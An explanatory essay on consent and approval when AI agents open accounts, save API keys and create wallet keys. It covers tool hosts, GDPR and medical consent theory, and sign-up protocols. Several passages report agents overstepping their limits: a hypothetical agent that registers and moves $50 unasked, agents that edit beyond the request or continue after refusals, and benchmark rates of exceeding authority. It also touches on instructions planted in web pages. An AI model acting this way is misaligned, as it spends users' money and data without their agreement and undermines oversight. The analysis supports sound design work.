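# User approval for AI agents that sign up for services, store credentials or create cryptographic keys

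## What happens when an agent signs up, keeps a credential or makes a key

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it carry out tasks, such as searching the web, running programs or editing files. Some agents can now also open accounts with outside companies, store the secret codes those companies issue, and generate the keys that control digital money. These accounts, codes and keys remain after the task ends. User approval here means that a person sees a specific act before it happens and allows or refuses it.

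Companies already let agents sign up and receive credentials. On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and apps, announced that agents could open a Cloudflare account for their users, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and receive a credential for putting an app online. A person still had to accept Cloudflare's terms. Stripe, the payments company that designed the scheme with Cloudflare, limited an agent's spending with any one provider to $100 a month by default. Browser Use, which runs web browsers for agents to control, gives an agent a working key after it answers a short challenge, and a person can claim the account later through a link.

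### The program that can stop an act

A language model produces text, and it needs another program, the host, to send an email or open an account. The model requests an action by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, for instance "run this command" or "write this file". Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle for its Claude models. The host sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model answers with one or more tool calls, and the host runs them and sends back the whole conversation with the results added. This repeats until the model stops calling tools.

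After the model answers, the host can pause before running anything and show the user an approval request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does this with a box on the screen. In Anthropic's example, the box shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and four choices: yes, yes without asking again for that kind of command, yes with a switch to automatic review, and no. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules. If a user types "ask me before you sign up for anything", the instruction affects what the model attempts but doesn't restrict what the host will run.

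Some tools run without the pause. Anthropic can run web searches, page fetches and code on its own servers, and the host usually receives notice of such a call only after it has finished. An approval request would then come too late, so the real decision is whether to enable the tool at all.

Nothing obliges a host to ask for approval, either. The overview of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, states that hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, but also that the protocol cannot enforce this. The "must" is also lowercase, and in that document such words carry their formal meaning only in capitals. The Model Context Protocol's more detailed *Tools* (2026) uses capitals, but only for the weaker word SHOULD. It states that a person SHOULD always be able to deny a call and that the software SHOULD show the inputs before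 sending them, so a developer can leave both out and still follow the protocol.

### Credentials and keys

A credential is a secret that gives its holder access to something. A password lets its holder log in as the account's owner and usually change the account's settings. An API key is a long string that a service issues for programs to use, and its holder can send requests that count against the account's allowance or bill. An access token also lets its holder send requests, but only within limits that the owner has approved, and only until it expires or the issuer revokes it.

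*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party who has it can use, without proving they hold a further key. Its sample token lasts one hour. API keys generally work the same way, except that many have no expiry date.

A pair of keys, one private and one public, controls a digital wallet. Whoever holds the private key can authorise payments from the wallet. Someone with only the public key can check those payments and send money to the wallet, but cannot spend from it. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compares the private key to a password and the public key to an email address.

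No company has to issue these keys. On Ethereum, a widely used payment ledger, software picks a random private key of 64 hexadecimal characters and calculates the public key from it. Nobody can work back from the public key to the private one. The wallet's address is the last 20 bytes of a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the public key. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the project's documentation, opening this kind of account costs nothing, and the money stays on the ledger rather than in the wallet, where a person can move it using the private key.

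### Ana's price tracker

Ana asks an assistant on her laptop to build a page that tracks prices at several online shops. The assistant will open an account at a data-collection service, save the API key the service issues, and create a wallet holding $50 to pay for requests.

The service is fictional, but its sign-up copies the March 2026 version of *Agent Signup* from Firecrawl, a company that sells automated reading of web pages. By September, Firecrawl was directing most users to sign in through a browser instead. Suppose also that Ana has set her host to skip every approval request. Claude Code has a mode that does this, which Anthropic advises using only in isolated environments.

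The agent finds Ana's email address in the project's settings. It makes a tool call, and the host sends the service a web request with three fields: her email address, a name for the agent, and "accept_terms" set to "true". Ana has now accepted terms she has not seen, at a company she may not have heard of. The service replies at once with an API key that already works. The key comes with 50 credits (the service's unit of use) and a deadline five days away. The reply also contains a link to the terms. Meanwhile, the service emails Ana two links, one to confirm the key and one to block it.

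The model's developer may also have the key. The host sends the result of every tool call back to the model, so if the model runs on its developer's servers, the API key goes there as part of the conversation unless the host removes it first.

Next the agent writes the key to a plain text file in the project folder. No outsider takes part in this step, but any program that runs under Ana's login can probably read the file.

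Then the agent runs a short script that generates a private key and adds it to the same file. If the script writes the key without printing it, nobody outside the laptop receives anything. The new wallet is empty, so the agent needs a source for the $50. Suppose Ana once connected her host to an account holding digital dollars. The agent sends 50 of them to the new address, and the public ledger records the transfer.

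When the free credits run out, Firecrawl's system would tell the agent to ask Ana for confirmation. Ana's imaginary service instead takes payment through x402, a method of paying for single web requests. Base, a blockchain network, says x402 payments need no human approval. In its description, the server answers a request with its price, the wallet signs a payment and sends the request again, and the server checks the payment and delivers the data.

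The page works, and Ana closes the assistant. Even if the agent never runs again, the service still has an account under her email address, and the text file still holds the API key and the wallet's private key. What is left of the $50 is still on the ledger, controlled by that private key. Anyone who copies the file next month can empty the wallet and, if the API key is still valid, use Ana's account to collect data.

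If Ana ignores the email, the API key stops working after five days. If she confirms, the service merges the key into her account and gives it the full limits of her plan. Confirming is a safety check for the service, since it shows that a real person is behind the key. For Ana, it also means that a key with 50 credits, already saved in a text file and perhaps in a chat log, becomes a good deal more powerful.

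### Why this is not like reading a file

According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code by default reads files without asking, but asks before it edits a file or runs most shell commands. Reading a file carries some risk because its text may go to the company that runs the model. But that company was already part of the session, reading doesn't change the file, and nobody gains the ability to act in Ana's name.

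Opening the account involves a third party with its own records and terms. The saved key and the wallet key give lasting authority that can be used at any hour, even when Ana's laptop is shut. She cannot undo some of these changes without someone else's help.

A host that classifies actions by type of tool will miss many sign-ups and saved credentials. In Claude Code, a sign-up sent from the command line is a shell command, like running a test suite, and saving an API key is a file edit, like correcting a typo. A container (a sealed-off environment for running software) protects the files outside it, but an agent inside can still open real accounts if the container has an internet connection.

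Small misreadings are also harder to undo. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* relays a comment that in Cloudflare's own demonstration video, the user asked for the domain superseal.club and the agent took superseal.cc. An agent that opens the wrong file can open another, but a domain is a purchase, and the developer Patrick Hughes, whom InfoQ quotes, wrote of such purchases that "these do not unwind".

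### Who can revoke the result

| Act | What remains | Who can end it | What happens if Ana deletes her copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Perhaps a copy of the text in the conversation | There is no authority to revoke | She loses her file; the conversation keeps its copy |
| Opening an account | An account and an acceptance of terms in her name | The service, at her request or by its own choice | She has no copy; the account is at the service |
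| Saving an API key | A secret that works until it expires or the service cancels it | The service, often through a control that it gives her | The key still works for anyone else who has it |
| Creating a wallet key | A secret that controls the unspent money | Nobody; she can only move the money elsewhere | She may lose the money, and any other copy still works |

What Ana can do about the account depends largely on the service. With one click on Firecrawl's blocking link, she can disable the key and block later agent sign-ups from the same email address. (To block them, the company presumably has to keep some record of the address.) By contrast, a commenter whom InfoQ quotes recalled that the hosting company Fly.io used to create accounts for its customers at Sentry, another software firm, and that customers could reach these accounts only through Fly.io and could not transfer them. This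 is one person's recollection, and no AI agent was involved. But Ana could easily face the same difficulty, because a person who did not open an account may lack whatever the service requires to close it.

An API key is valid as long as the service accepts it, whether or not the file is still on Ana's laptop. Jones and Hardt describe the same arrangement for tokens, where the server checks each one and rejects any that have expired or that the issuer has revoked. So Ana has to revoke the key at the service, which requires control of the account.

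The wallet key has no issuer, and the SEC's staff warn that nobody can change or replace a private key once it exists and that losing it means losing the assets permanently. If Ana suspects that someone has copied hers, she has to move the money to a new wallet before that person can. If she tidies up after the project by deleting the file, and it holds the only copy of the key, she loses access to the money for good. In practice, she gets back money already spent only if the service refunds it.

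Different designs would change these answers. Cloudflare also offers temporary accounts for agents, which it deletes after 60 minutes if no person claims them. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, manages its *Agentic Wallet* itself. The agent never handles a private key and can spend only within limits the user sets. With this wallet, Ana could set a limit and would have a company to turn to. She would also take on the risk that the company holding the keys gets hacked, shuts down or goes bankrupt, a risk the SEC's staff point out.

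An act that is easy to revoke can cost more than one that is hard to revoke. Ana can lose at most the $50 in her wallet, however many people copy its key. She could cancel an API key in a minute once she knew of a problem, but if the key is tied to a paid plan, there may be no limit on the charges. Hughes imagines an agent stuck retrying a faulty request to a service that charges by use, so that a $5 task has cost $400 by morning.

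## What counts as consent to an agent's act

Ana's assistant opened an account, saved a key and moved $50 without anyone asking her. But Ana had requested a price tracker, switched off her host's approval requests and, earlier, connected the host to her money. Giving five different things separate names makes it easier to judge whether any of her actions amounts to consent.

### Notice, authentication, authorization, approval and consent

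Notice means telling a person about an act. The service's email to Ana, with links to confirm or block the key, is notice because she learns from it that an account exists, whether or not she wanted one.

Authentication means checking who is making a request. When Ana's page requests prices from the service, the service checks the API key and treats the request as hers. It would also treat a thief's request as hers if the thief had a copy of the key. An agent can pass an identity check even if no user has given it any authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents can access, calls for two checks on every action, one of the agent's own identity and one of the authority that a user has passed on to it.

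Authorization means granting someone the power to act. Ana authorized payments when she connected her host to her digital dollars. That authorization covered the $50 transfer, although she had never thought about a wallet.

Approval means answering yes to a particular request. Ana didn't approve anything, because she had set the host to skip approval requests. If they had been on, she would have seen a shell command containing a web address and three fields, and pressing "yes" would have counted as approval.

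Consent means deciding to let someone do what they would otherwise have no right to do. *Advance research directives*, an article on medical research, describes a view of consent as an act of communication that changes what the other person may do and can also affect third parties. If Ana had typed "open an account with this company under my email address", she would have consented without being asked for approval, and the company would have had good reason to treat the account as hers. If she had instead pressed "yes" on a box labelled "Run setup script", without knowing that it would open an account, she would have approved the command but not consented to the registration.

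### A real decision and a valid form

This gap has long existed in medicine. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argued in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that people use "informed consent" in two senses. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person who substantially understands a proposal, and is not controlled by others, intentionally authorizes a professional to carry it out. The second is effective consent, which is any consent that satisfies the institution's rules.

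On their account, to authorize something a person has to use their own right to decide, give someone else permission to proceed, and knowingly take on some of the responsibility. A patient who gives in because the doctor has ordered a treatment has agreed to it without authorizing it, much as a child who submits to a principal's punishment hasn't given permission for it.

Faden and Beauchamp imagine a 19-year-old, Carol, whose twin sister urgently needs a kidney. Carol is well informed, has expected this moment for years and agrees to donate. But people in her state cannot consent to surgery until they are 21, so her decision is real but has no legal effect. Faden and Beauchamp also describe the reverse case, a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient had not.

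Ana's sign-up is the reverse case. Setting the "accept_terms" field to "true" satisfied the service's rule, although no person had decided anything. Hosts have their own rule that pressing "yes" releases the tool call. A host can enforce that rule without error and still get a "yes" from people who don't know what they are allowing. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which builds a formal model of authorization among many agents, concedes that a record of someone authorizing an act does not establish that they were informed, competent or free from coercion.

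Faden and Beauchamp use real authorization as the standard for judging consent rules. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more real authorizations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and accepts fewer consents that meet the formal requirements without being real authorizations. They also consider the burden of asking, and they leave open whether procedures with minimal risk need consent at all.

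*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) rejects autonomous authorization as the test of valid consent in clinical research and replaces it with the fairness of the transaction. Applied to agents, a similar view might let a host rely on Ana's "yes" to a clear question even if she only skimmed it. This view has some merit, because a host can't know how carefully she read the question, and an adult who approves a plain question without reading it properly can't put all the blame on the software. But it doesn't help a host that asked an unclear question or didn't ask at all.

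### The conditions of valid consent

Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The GDPR governs personal data, so it applies to the use of Ana's email address much more than to the creation of a wallet key, but its conditions are a sensible test for both. *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (European Data Protection Board, 2020) explains how regulators interpret these conditions. Silence, pre-ticked boxes and merely continuing to use a service don't count as affirmative actions.

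Consent has to come before the act. The Board reasons that a company needs a lawful basis before it starts using the data.

Consent has to be specific, which means that different purposes need separate answers. In the Board's example, a retailer's customers cannot validly consent through a single request to both receiving marketing emails and having their details passed to other companies in its group. Likewise, if Ana gives a single "yes" to "Set up data access?", nobody can tell whether she meant the account, the stored key or the $50. This condition is harder for an agent to meet than for a shop. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that passes a user's address to one provider while booking a restaurant and, if that attempt fails, may expose data to others. Nobody could have known which company would end up with the address when the user agreed.

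To be informed, a person must at least know who wants to use the data, for what purpose, which data they want, and that consent can be withdrawn. The Board adds that companies may not hide this information in general terms and conditions. But the person's understanding is what ultimately matters. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician about to have an operation could give well-informed consent even if nobody had told her anything. *Contentment is not consent*, a legal article on the confinement of disabled people, reports the philosopher Dougherty's principle that valid consent requires being in a good enough position to decide, which includes understanding the risks, benefits and alternatives. For Ana, an important alternative is that the agent might be able to read the shops' public pages without an account.

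The person who answers must also be entitled to decide. Ana can decide about her own email address and her own $50, but not about a colleague's address in the same settings file.

Freedom to refuse means that saying "no" brings no penalty. The Board discusses a photo-editing app that won't run unless users share their location for advertising, which photo editing doesn't need. It finds that such consent is not free. It treats deception the same way as pressure. If Ana's agent tells her that the project cannot continue without an account, and it can, her "yes" counts for little as consent. If the claim is true, losing the price tracker is a consequence of refusing rather than a penalty.

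A refusal does not have to meet the conditions for consent. According to *Contentment is not consent*, an objection has moral and legal force even when it comes from someone who could not have given valid consent. So a host should respect Ana's hurried, badly informed "no", but an equally hurried and badly informed "yes" would give it much weaker grounds for acting.

Consent also has to be revocable. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on agents that act inside people's existing accounts, proposes that users should be able to end an agent's authority and keep the account, and that doing so should cancel active credentials and stop pending automated actions. A person must be able to withdraw permission for whatever has not happened yet, but not every act has to be reversible. Carol could not get her kidney back, and nobody would call her consent defective for that reason. Withdrawal may also fail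 in part, since another agent may keep acting on the old permission and companies further along may already have stored the data. Nobody can cancel a wallet key, so Ana can only stop adding money and move out what is left. What she knew beforehand matters more when she can take back less.

### Does asking for the page cover the sign-up?

Ana's agent has a defence. People who delegate a job don't list every step of it, and they would be annoyed by an assistant that asked about each one. The argument runs like this:

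1. Ana asked for an outcome, a working price tracker.
2. Whoever asks for an outcome authorizes the means necessary to reach it.
3. Registering with the data service was necessary.
4. So Ana authorized the registration, and the agent had no need to ask.

The opening premise is true but imprecise. Ana asked for a page that tracks prices at several shops. She didn't say how often it should update, or whether she would accept three shops if the fourth required a paid service. An agent that chooses the most demanding version of a request without telling the user can make almost any step look necessary.

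Premise 3 is usually the weak one. Registration was necessary only because the agent chose a service that required it. The agent might have read the shops' pages directly, used an account Ana already had, or asked her to sign up herself. Regulators also interpret necessity strictly. The GDPR lets a company use personal data that it needs to perform a contract, such as a delivery address, but the Board requires a direct and objective link between the use of the data and the contract. The GDPR also treats necessity and consent as separate legal grounds, so a company that needs the address can use it without asking for consent, but the customer's silence still doesn't count as consent.

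That leaves the principle in premise 2, which has evidence for and against it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. Three computer-science students judged whether the assistant should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In twelve pairs of scenarios, only the instruction changed. For example, the same calendar edit followed either a request to move a meeting or a request to look for conflicts and report back. When the user had not asked for the action, the share of "act" votes fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in eight of the twelve cases most of the students still thought the assistant should go ahead. They were willing to allow even actions that were not necessary to carry out the request. The ten language models tested were far stricter, and their rates of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage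 points.

The sample is small, with only three students and pairs from only three families of scenarios. Another of Pochampally's examples counts against the principle. A user asks an assistant to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a file to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do this. Permanently deleting it is harder to justify, although the request is the same and the folder ends up just as clean.

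Students who worked with a real agent were also warier. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer-science undergraduates completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. In one task, the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. Although sending it was part of the assignment, the students' wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 on a five-point scale, the highest of the five tasks. Participants objected to actions they had not been able to preview even when they rated the result a success. The group was small, and the researchers had written the tasks. The students had plainly authorized the sending, but they wanted to see the message first. The last step of the agent's argument therefore fails as well, because even when a request does authorize an act, there can be good reason to check with the user before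 carrying it out.

Premise 2 is true of means that the person would expect from the request and that have little downside, but it fails where knowing about the means might have changed the person's mind about the outcome. Ana's request covers reading her project files, writing the page, running it on her laptop and probably fetching public web pages. It does not cover opening an account with a company she never mentioned, or transferring $50. Had she written "use this company, and sign me up", the argument would cover opening the account and receiving an API key, since nobody who asks to be signed up for a data service can sensibly object to getting access to it. It still wouldn't cover saving the key in a plain text file, because the agent could have stored it somewhere safer.

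### What an agent may do and what its user asked for

Programmers who work with agents every day make a similar distinction. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them based in Sweden, and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, the project's introductory document. Both agents stayed within their permissions. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do.

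The survey results support this. Of the respondents, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 81.3% said they were more likely to grant one with clear limits on access. A majority (58.9%) said they would never let an agent have their email or other personal information, which may well include the address that Ana's agent found in her settings.

The evidence on overreach itself is thinner, because the stories come from a few interviews. The researchers dropped a survey question on unexpected behaviour because its fixed answers were too restrictive, so the study doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in this way. The survey also relied on respondents' descriptions of their own habits, and volunteers from professional networks and online forums may have stronger views than most. The study dealt with files, commands and data rather than new accounts,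 but it still fits Ana's case. She widened what her agent may do by switching off approval requests, but she asked only for a price tracker.

Refusals raise the same difficulty. After a third interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, it stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether Codex was still complying with the refusals. If Ana refuses a payment to one data service, she may mean "not this company" or "don't spend money", and a "no" button does not record which.

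### Hard cases

Suppose Ana ends her request with "do whatever you need". Faden and Beauchamp allow very broad authorizations, even from the unusual patient who lets a physician make every treatment decision, as long as she understands that she is doing so. They were dismayed by a survey in which one of the public's most popular explanations of informed consent was letting the doctor do whatever is necessary or best. European privacy law is stricter. Consent cannot cover an open-ended set of activities, according to JD Supra's *Chapter 8*, part of a guide to the GDPR. *MobileGrail* (2026), which develops a safety filter for agents that operate phones, holds that the instruction "do what Ella tells you" does not by itself authorize a newly introduced transfer of money to Ella. Ana's phrase gives the agent more freedom to choose ordinary means, such as which programming library to use. It covers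 opening a new account only if she knew, when she typed it, that her agent opens accounts.

If a web page or an add-on file contains an instruction to register, whoever wrote it has no right to decide for Ana. *MobileGrail* distinguishes filling in a detail from adding an operation. An agent may copy the address from a booking confirmation into a calendar entry that the user requested, but if the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, the user has not authorized that. Similarly, once Ana has decided to sign up for a service, the agent can use the service's documentation to find out which fields are required. If Ana wrote "follow the setup guide on this page", the guide's steps count as her instructions only if she had read it, because otherwise she was trusting a stranger to fill them in.

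Ordinary pressure to finish a job may be a bigger worry than planted instructions. Pochampally cites AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressure than under hidden instructions from outsiders.

An employee who approves a registration at work may be in Carol's position. She understands the request and freely agrees, but her decision may not be effective if her employer hasn't given her the power to accept a supplier's terms. A colleague who has that power gives effective consent on the employer's behalf even by clicking without reading. If the account is to be in the employee's own name, the problem is whether her consent is free. The Board thinks it unlikely that staff can refuse an employer's request to use their personal data without fearing the consequences, so it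 accepts their consent only in exceptional circumstances, where refusing has no adverse effect. An employer could avoid much of this by using a company address and naming a person to decide about new services.

Sometimes the agent asks only after it has sent the user's email address. Ana can then decide whether to confirm the key, and her consent may be valid for everything the key does from then on. It doesn't retroactively authorize the disclosure of her address, although she may decide that she doesn't mind. A question such as "I've started the registration with your address, shall I finish?" invites a single answer about both the disclosure and the next step. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their instructions, separates the two by scripting a simulated user to agree only to what the original instruction covers and withhold consent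 from the rest. Real people in a hurry will mostly type "yes". Pochampally tried that reply on language models that had stopped to ask, and it settled 97.5% of simple permission questions but worked far less reliably when the question also asked for missing information.

Finally, Ana may have installed an add-on whose documentation said it would register her with a data service. If she read that line and installed the add-on because of it, she has consented, and asking her again would add little. If she never opened the page, the developer disclosed the registration but Ana did not agree to it. Installing the add-on doesn't by itself show agreement, since people install add-ons for many reasons and the Board wants a request for consent to be separate from other matters. The developer can fairly answer that Ana had every chance to look, which is a good defence against a charge of concealment,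 but the agent still needs her agreement before it uses her email address.

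## Registering with an outside service: where the approval can be placed

If Ana has to agree before the agent uses her email address, the service or the host has to ask her first. Some services show a person a consent screen before they create anything, while others issue a working key and email the person afterwards. The host can ask earlier, before the agent contacts the service.

### The first request to an unknown address

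Suppose the agent only reads the data service's documentation. To find the site, Ana's laptop sends the domain name to a name server, often one that her internet provider runs. It then connects to the site, which receives her IP address (the number that identifies her internet connection), the time, the exact page address and usually a line naming the software. An IP address often reveals a person's city, and perhaps her employer if she is at work. The page address can reveal more, because programs sometimes put search terms or an email address in it. If the model developer's servers fetch the page, the site receives the developer's IP address instead of Ana's, but the developer sees the request.

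None of this requires an account, and the service may keep it. *For apps*, a guide from WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to other businesses, recommends that services record the IP address when an agent registers and again during the claim step. A service that follows this advice has a record of Ana's IP address even if she never takes up the account.

An agent can also act on a site without signing up. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on outside websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies.

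A host can restrict an agent's first contact with outside services to a standing list of approved domains. A filter checks the domain of each outgoing request against the list, lets matches through, and either blocks anything else or asks the user. This works only if every request passes through the filter. If the host checks its page-fetching tool but not shell commands, the agent can send the same request from the command line. A stricter set-up runs the agent in a container whose only route to the internet is through the filter. The filter also has to check redirects, since an approved site can forward the agent to one that isn't on the list.

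A filter that sorts requests by domain can't always separate registration from an agent's other requests. Firecrawl takes agent sign-ups at api.firecrawl.dev, the same domain that agents use to collect data. If Ana approves that domain for collecting data, she also lets the agent register there, unless the filter examines the full address. A filter outside the host usually can't do this, because encryption hides everything but the domain. WorkOS's sample configuration puts registration on a separate domain, but agents also get their access tokens there, so blocking it would cut off an agent whose account Ana had already approved.

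Instead of using a fixed list, the host can ask the user about each new domain. It holds the first request, asks "Allow requests to api.example.com?", and remembers the answer for the session or the project. If Ana says no, her laptop sends nothing to the service. But she knows very little when she decides, because she sees only a domain name and the agent may not yet have read the page that would explain what the company does.

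Even a small project can involve a dozen domains, most of them supplying code libraries. A list of allowed domains works well for those, and asking the user works well when a company is new to them. In both cases Ana has only allowed the agent to contact a company, not to open an account there, so the host should ask about registration separately.

### The user opens the account

In the simplest sign-up design, Ana creates the account herself. WorkOS's *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) describes an agent that asks the user to stop what she is doing, open a browser, create an account, generate an API key and paste it back. Ana decides to become a customer when she fills in the form, and she decides to let the agent act as one when she pastes the key. Before that last step, the agent has at most visited the service's website. The interruption is a drawback, but it comes when she can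 see the company's name, prices and terms. The bigger weakness is that the key often lets the agent do more than the task requires.

OAuth lets Ana grant access without copying a key. The host opens the service's authorization page in her browser, using a URL that includes an identifier for the program, the scope it requests and a return address. She signs in, or creates an account if she has none. The service shows a consent screen with the program's name and the access it requests. If she accepts, the service sends her browser to the return address with a short-lived code, and the host exchanges the code for an access token. If she refuses, the host gets an error and no token.

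By the time she sees the screen, the service knows which program is asking and what it wants. It has not issued the agent anything. The service also writes the screen, so the agent can't soften the wording. (An agent that controls Ana's browser while she is signed in could still press the button, and the service would have trouble telling the difference.)

### Knowing the program but not the person

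A service must identify the program requesting access before it shows a consent screen. Developers traditionally registered each program with each service in advance and received an identifier. Advance registration doesn't suit agents, which may connect to services their developers have never dealt with.

In dynamic client registration, a program sends the service a short description with its name and return addresses, and the service replies with an identifier. In an open system, any program can register under any name. WorkOS's *How an MCP client should tell your OAuth server who it is* (2026) says the standard requires no expiry or clean-up, so a busy service collects identifiers without limit. According to WorkOS, the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol deprecated the method and recommended client metadata documents instead. Removal is at least twelve months off.

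A client metadata document is a description of a program that the developer publishes at a web address, which the program uses as its identifier. The service fetches the document and checks that the identifier in it exactly matches the address and that it lists the return address the program gave. A fake program can quote a well-known program's address, but the service will send the code only to a return address that the real developer has listed. This protects web applications better than programs on a laptop. For example, WorkOS's sample document lists return addresses on the user's own machine, where another program could be listening.

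If every check succeeds, the service can identify the software's publisher. But every copy of Ana's assistant presents the same web address, so the address can't show which user is behind a request, or that any user asked for an account. Dynamic registration can give each installation its own identifier, but that still identifies only a copy of the program, and neither description has a field for the user.

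WorkOS is a little unfair to both methods in presenting this as a gap that its own protocol fills. In an ordinary OAuth sign-in, the user grants authority in the next step, by signing in and accepting the consent screen. The gap matters in designs that leave out the consent screen.

### The agent registers first and a person claims the account later

WorkOS released auth.md in May 2026 for agents that arrive at a service with no account. A service publishes a text file of that name on its domain, with instructions that agents can follow to register. WorkOS calls one of the options "anonymous start". For Ana's agent it would go like this:

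1. The agent requests some data. The service refuses and points to its configuration files, where the agent finds the registration address.
2. The agent sends a request whose only content is that its type is "anonymous". The service creates a registration and returns a signed statement about it, a token for claiming it later, and two lists of scopes, one for before the claim and one for after.
3. The agent exchanges the signed statement for an access token and starts work. In the sample, the token lasts an hour and allows reading only.
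4. To attach the account to Ana, the agent sends the claim token and her email address. The service replies with a six-digit code and a link.
5. The agent shows Ana both. She opens the link, signs in at the service and types the code.
6. The service checks that she signed in with the same email address. It cancels the earlier access tokens and issues a new one, which in the sample also allows writing.

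Ana approves at step 5. By then the account is open and the agent may have been using it for days. The service also has her email address, which the agent sent before she typed anything. WorkOS's diagram shows the user asking to take ownership first, but the service has no way to check that she did.

WorkOS recommends that codes expire within ten minutes. A new attempt produces a new code and disables the old link. Services should allow very few wrong guesses, since a six-digit code has only a million possible values. For anonymous registrations, the suggested limits are five an hour from one IP address and 100 an hour in total. The service decides how long an unclaimed registration lasts.

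WorkOS also offers an option for services that don't want anyone using an unclaimed account. The agent supplies the user's email address at the start, and the service issues nothing usable until the user has signed in and typed the code. The user therefore approves before the account can be used, but after the agent has shared their email address.

WorkOS's pages differ on which way the code travels. In *Agent Registration*, the documentation for WorkOS's commercial version, the service's page shows the user the code, and she reads it to the agent. WorkOS's *auth.md*, a sample implementation, works the same way, except that the service first emails her a link to the page. Typing the code at the service seems the better habit, because people who get used to reading login codes to software will do it for a dishonest program too.

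Firecrawl's agent sign-up, the model for Ana's imaginary service, also issues a key before anyone has approved it. Besides having the 50-credit cap and the five-day deadline, an unconfirmed key works only in what the company calls index-only mode, without loading pages in a full browser. If an email address already has a pending key, the service rejects further sign-ups for that address until the person has dealt with the key. The sign-up URL is public, so anybody who knows Ana's email address can request a key in her name.

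Firecrawl at least emails Ana directly, using the address from the first request, so she can find out about the account even if the agent never mentions it. A service that uses anonymous start collects less information about her, but it has no address for notifying her, so she depends on the agent to tell her that the account exists. Even after the agent has supplied her address for a claim, under WorkOS's current instructions the service never emails her a code and relies on the agent to pass one on.

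### The agent's provider vouches for the user

A service can also rely on another company to confirm who the user is. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft internet standard dated 21 May 2026, describes a way to do this called ID-JAG. In its example, a company's staff use one sign-on system for both a wiki and a chat application. When an employee signs in to the wiki, the wiki asks the sign-on system for a signed assertion addressed to the chat service, containing the employee's identity, the wiki's identity and an expiry time. The chat service checks the signature and issues an access token.

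The user gets access, in the draft's words, "without a direct user-approval step at the authorization server". Parecki and colleagues reason that the chat service already trusts the sign-on system to identify its users, so it doesn't need to ask them for consent again. The chat service can still apply its own policy and refuse the assertion or grant less access than the wiki requested. It can also create an account on the spot for an employee who has never used it. Skipping the user's approval is often reasonable in a workplace, since the employer chose both applications and can decide which ones may connect.

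In auth.md, the company that runs the agent takes the place of the employer's sign-on system. WorkOS gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor as examples of providers that a service might trust. Ana has no employer deciding for her here, so someone has to ask her. In WorkOS's sequence, the agent asks whether she consents to having her identity asserted to the service, and it requests the assertion only after she agrees. When it asks, the agent has read the service's configuration files but has not disclosed her name or email address. This may be the best moment in any of these designs to ask, because the agent has identified the service but has not yet registered.

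The service cannot tell whether anyone asked the user to approve the connection. Parecki and colleagues define fields for the user, the intended service, the scope and the time of the last sign-in, but none for whether the user agreed to this particular connection. WorkOS tells services to reject an assertion if the user last signed in to her provider too long ago (by default, more than an hour), but this only checks authentication. If Ana signed in twenty minutes ago to ask for a price tracker, the service would accept the assertion even if she had never heard of that service.

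Parecki and colleagues also advise against using ID-JAG for programs that cannot securely store a secret of their own, which usually includes software installed on a laptop. They recommend that such programs send the user to an ordinary consent screen instead. If Ana's assistant follows that advice, it won't use ID-JAG directly, although a version running on its developer's servers could.

An auth.md service asks the user for confirmation in one case. If the email address in the assertion matches an existing account that was not previously linked to the provider that signed it, WorkOS requires the user to sign in to the service and confirm with a code. Otherwise, any trusted provider could take over a stranger's account by signing an assertion that contains the stranger's address. If no account matches, the service may create one without this confirmation.

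### A platform opens the account

The protocol that Cloudflare designed with Stripe makes a similar distinction. Ana installs Stripe's command-line tool, signs in and starts a project. The agent can then request a catalogue of services and choose among them. When it picks one from Cloudflare, Stripe confirms who she is. If her email address already has a Cloudflare account, she sees an OAuth consent screen. If it doesn't, Cloudflare creates an account automatically and sends the credentials to Stripe's tool, which stores them and makes them available to the agent.

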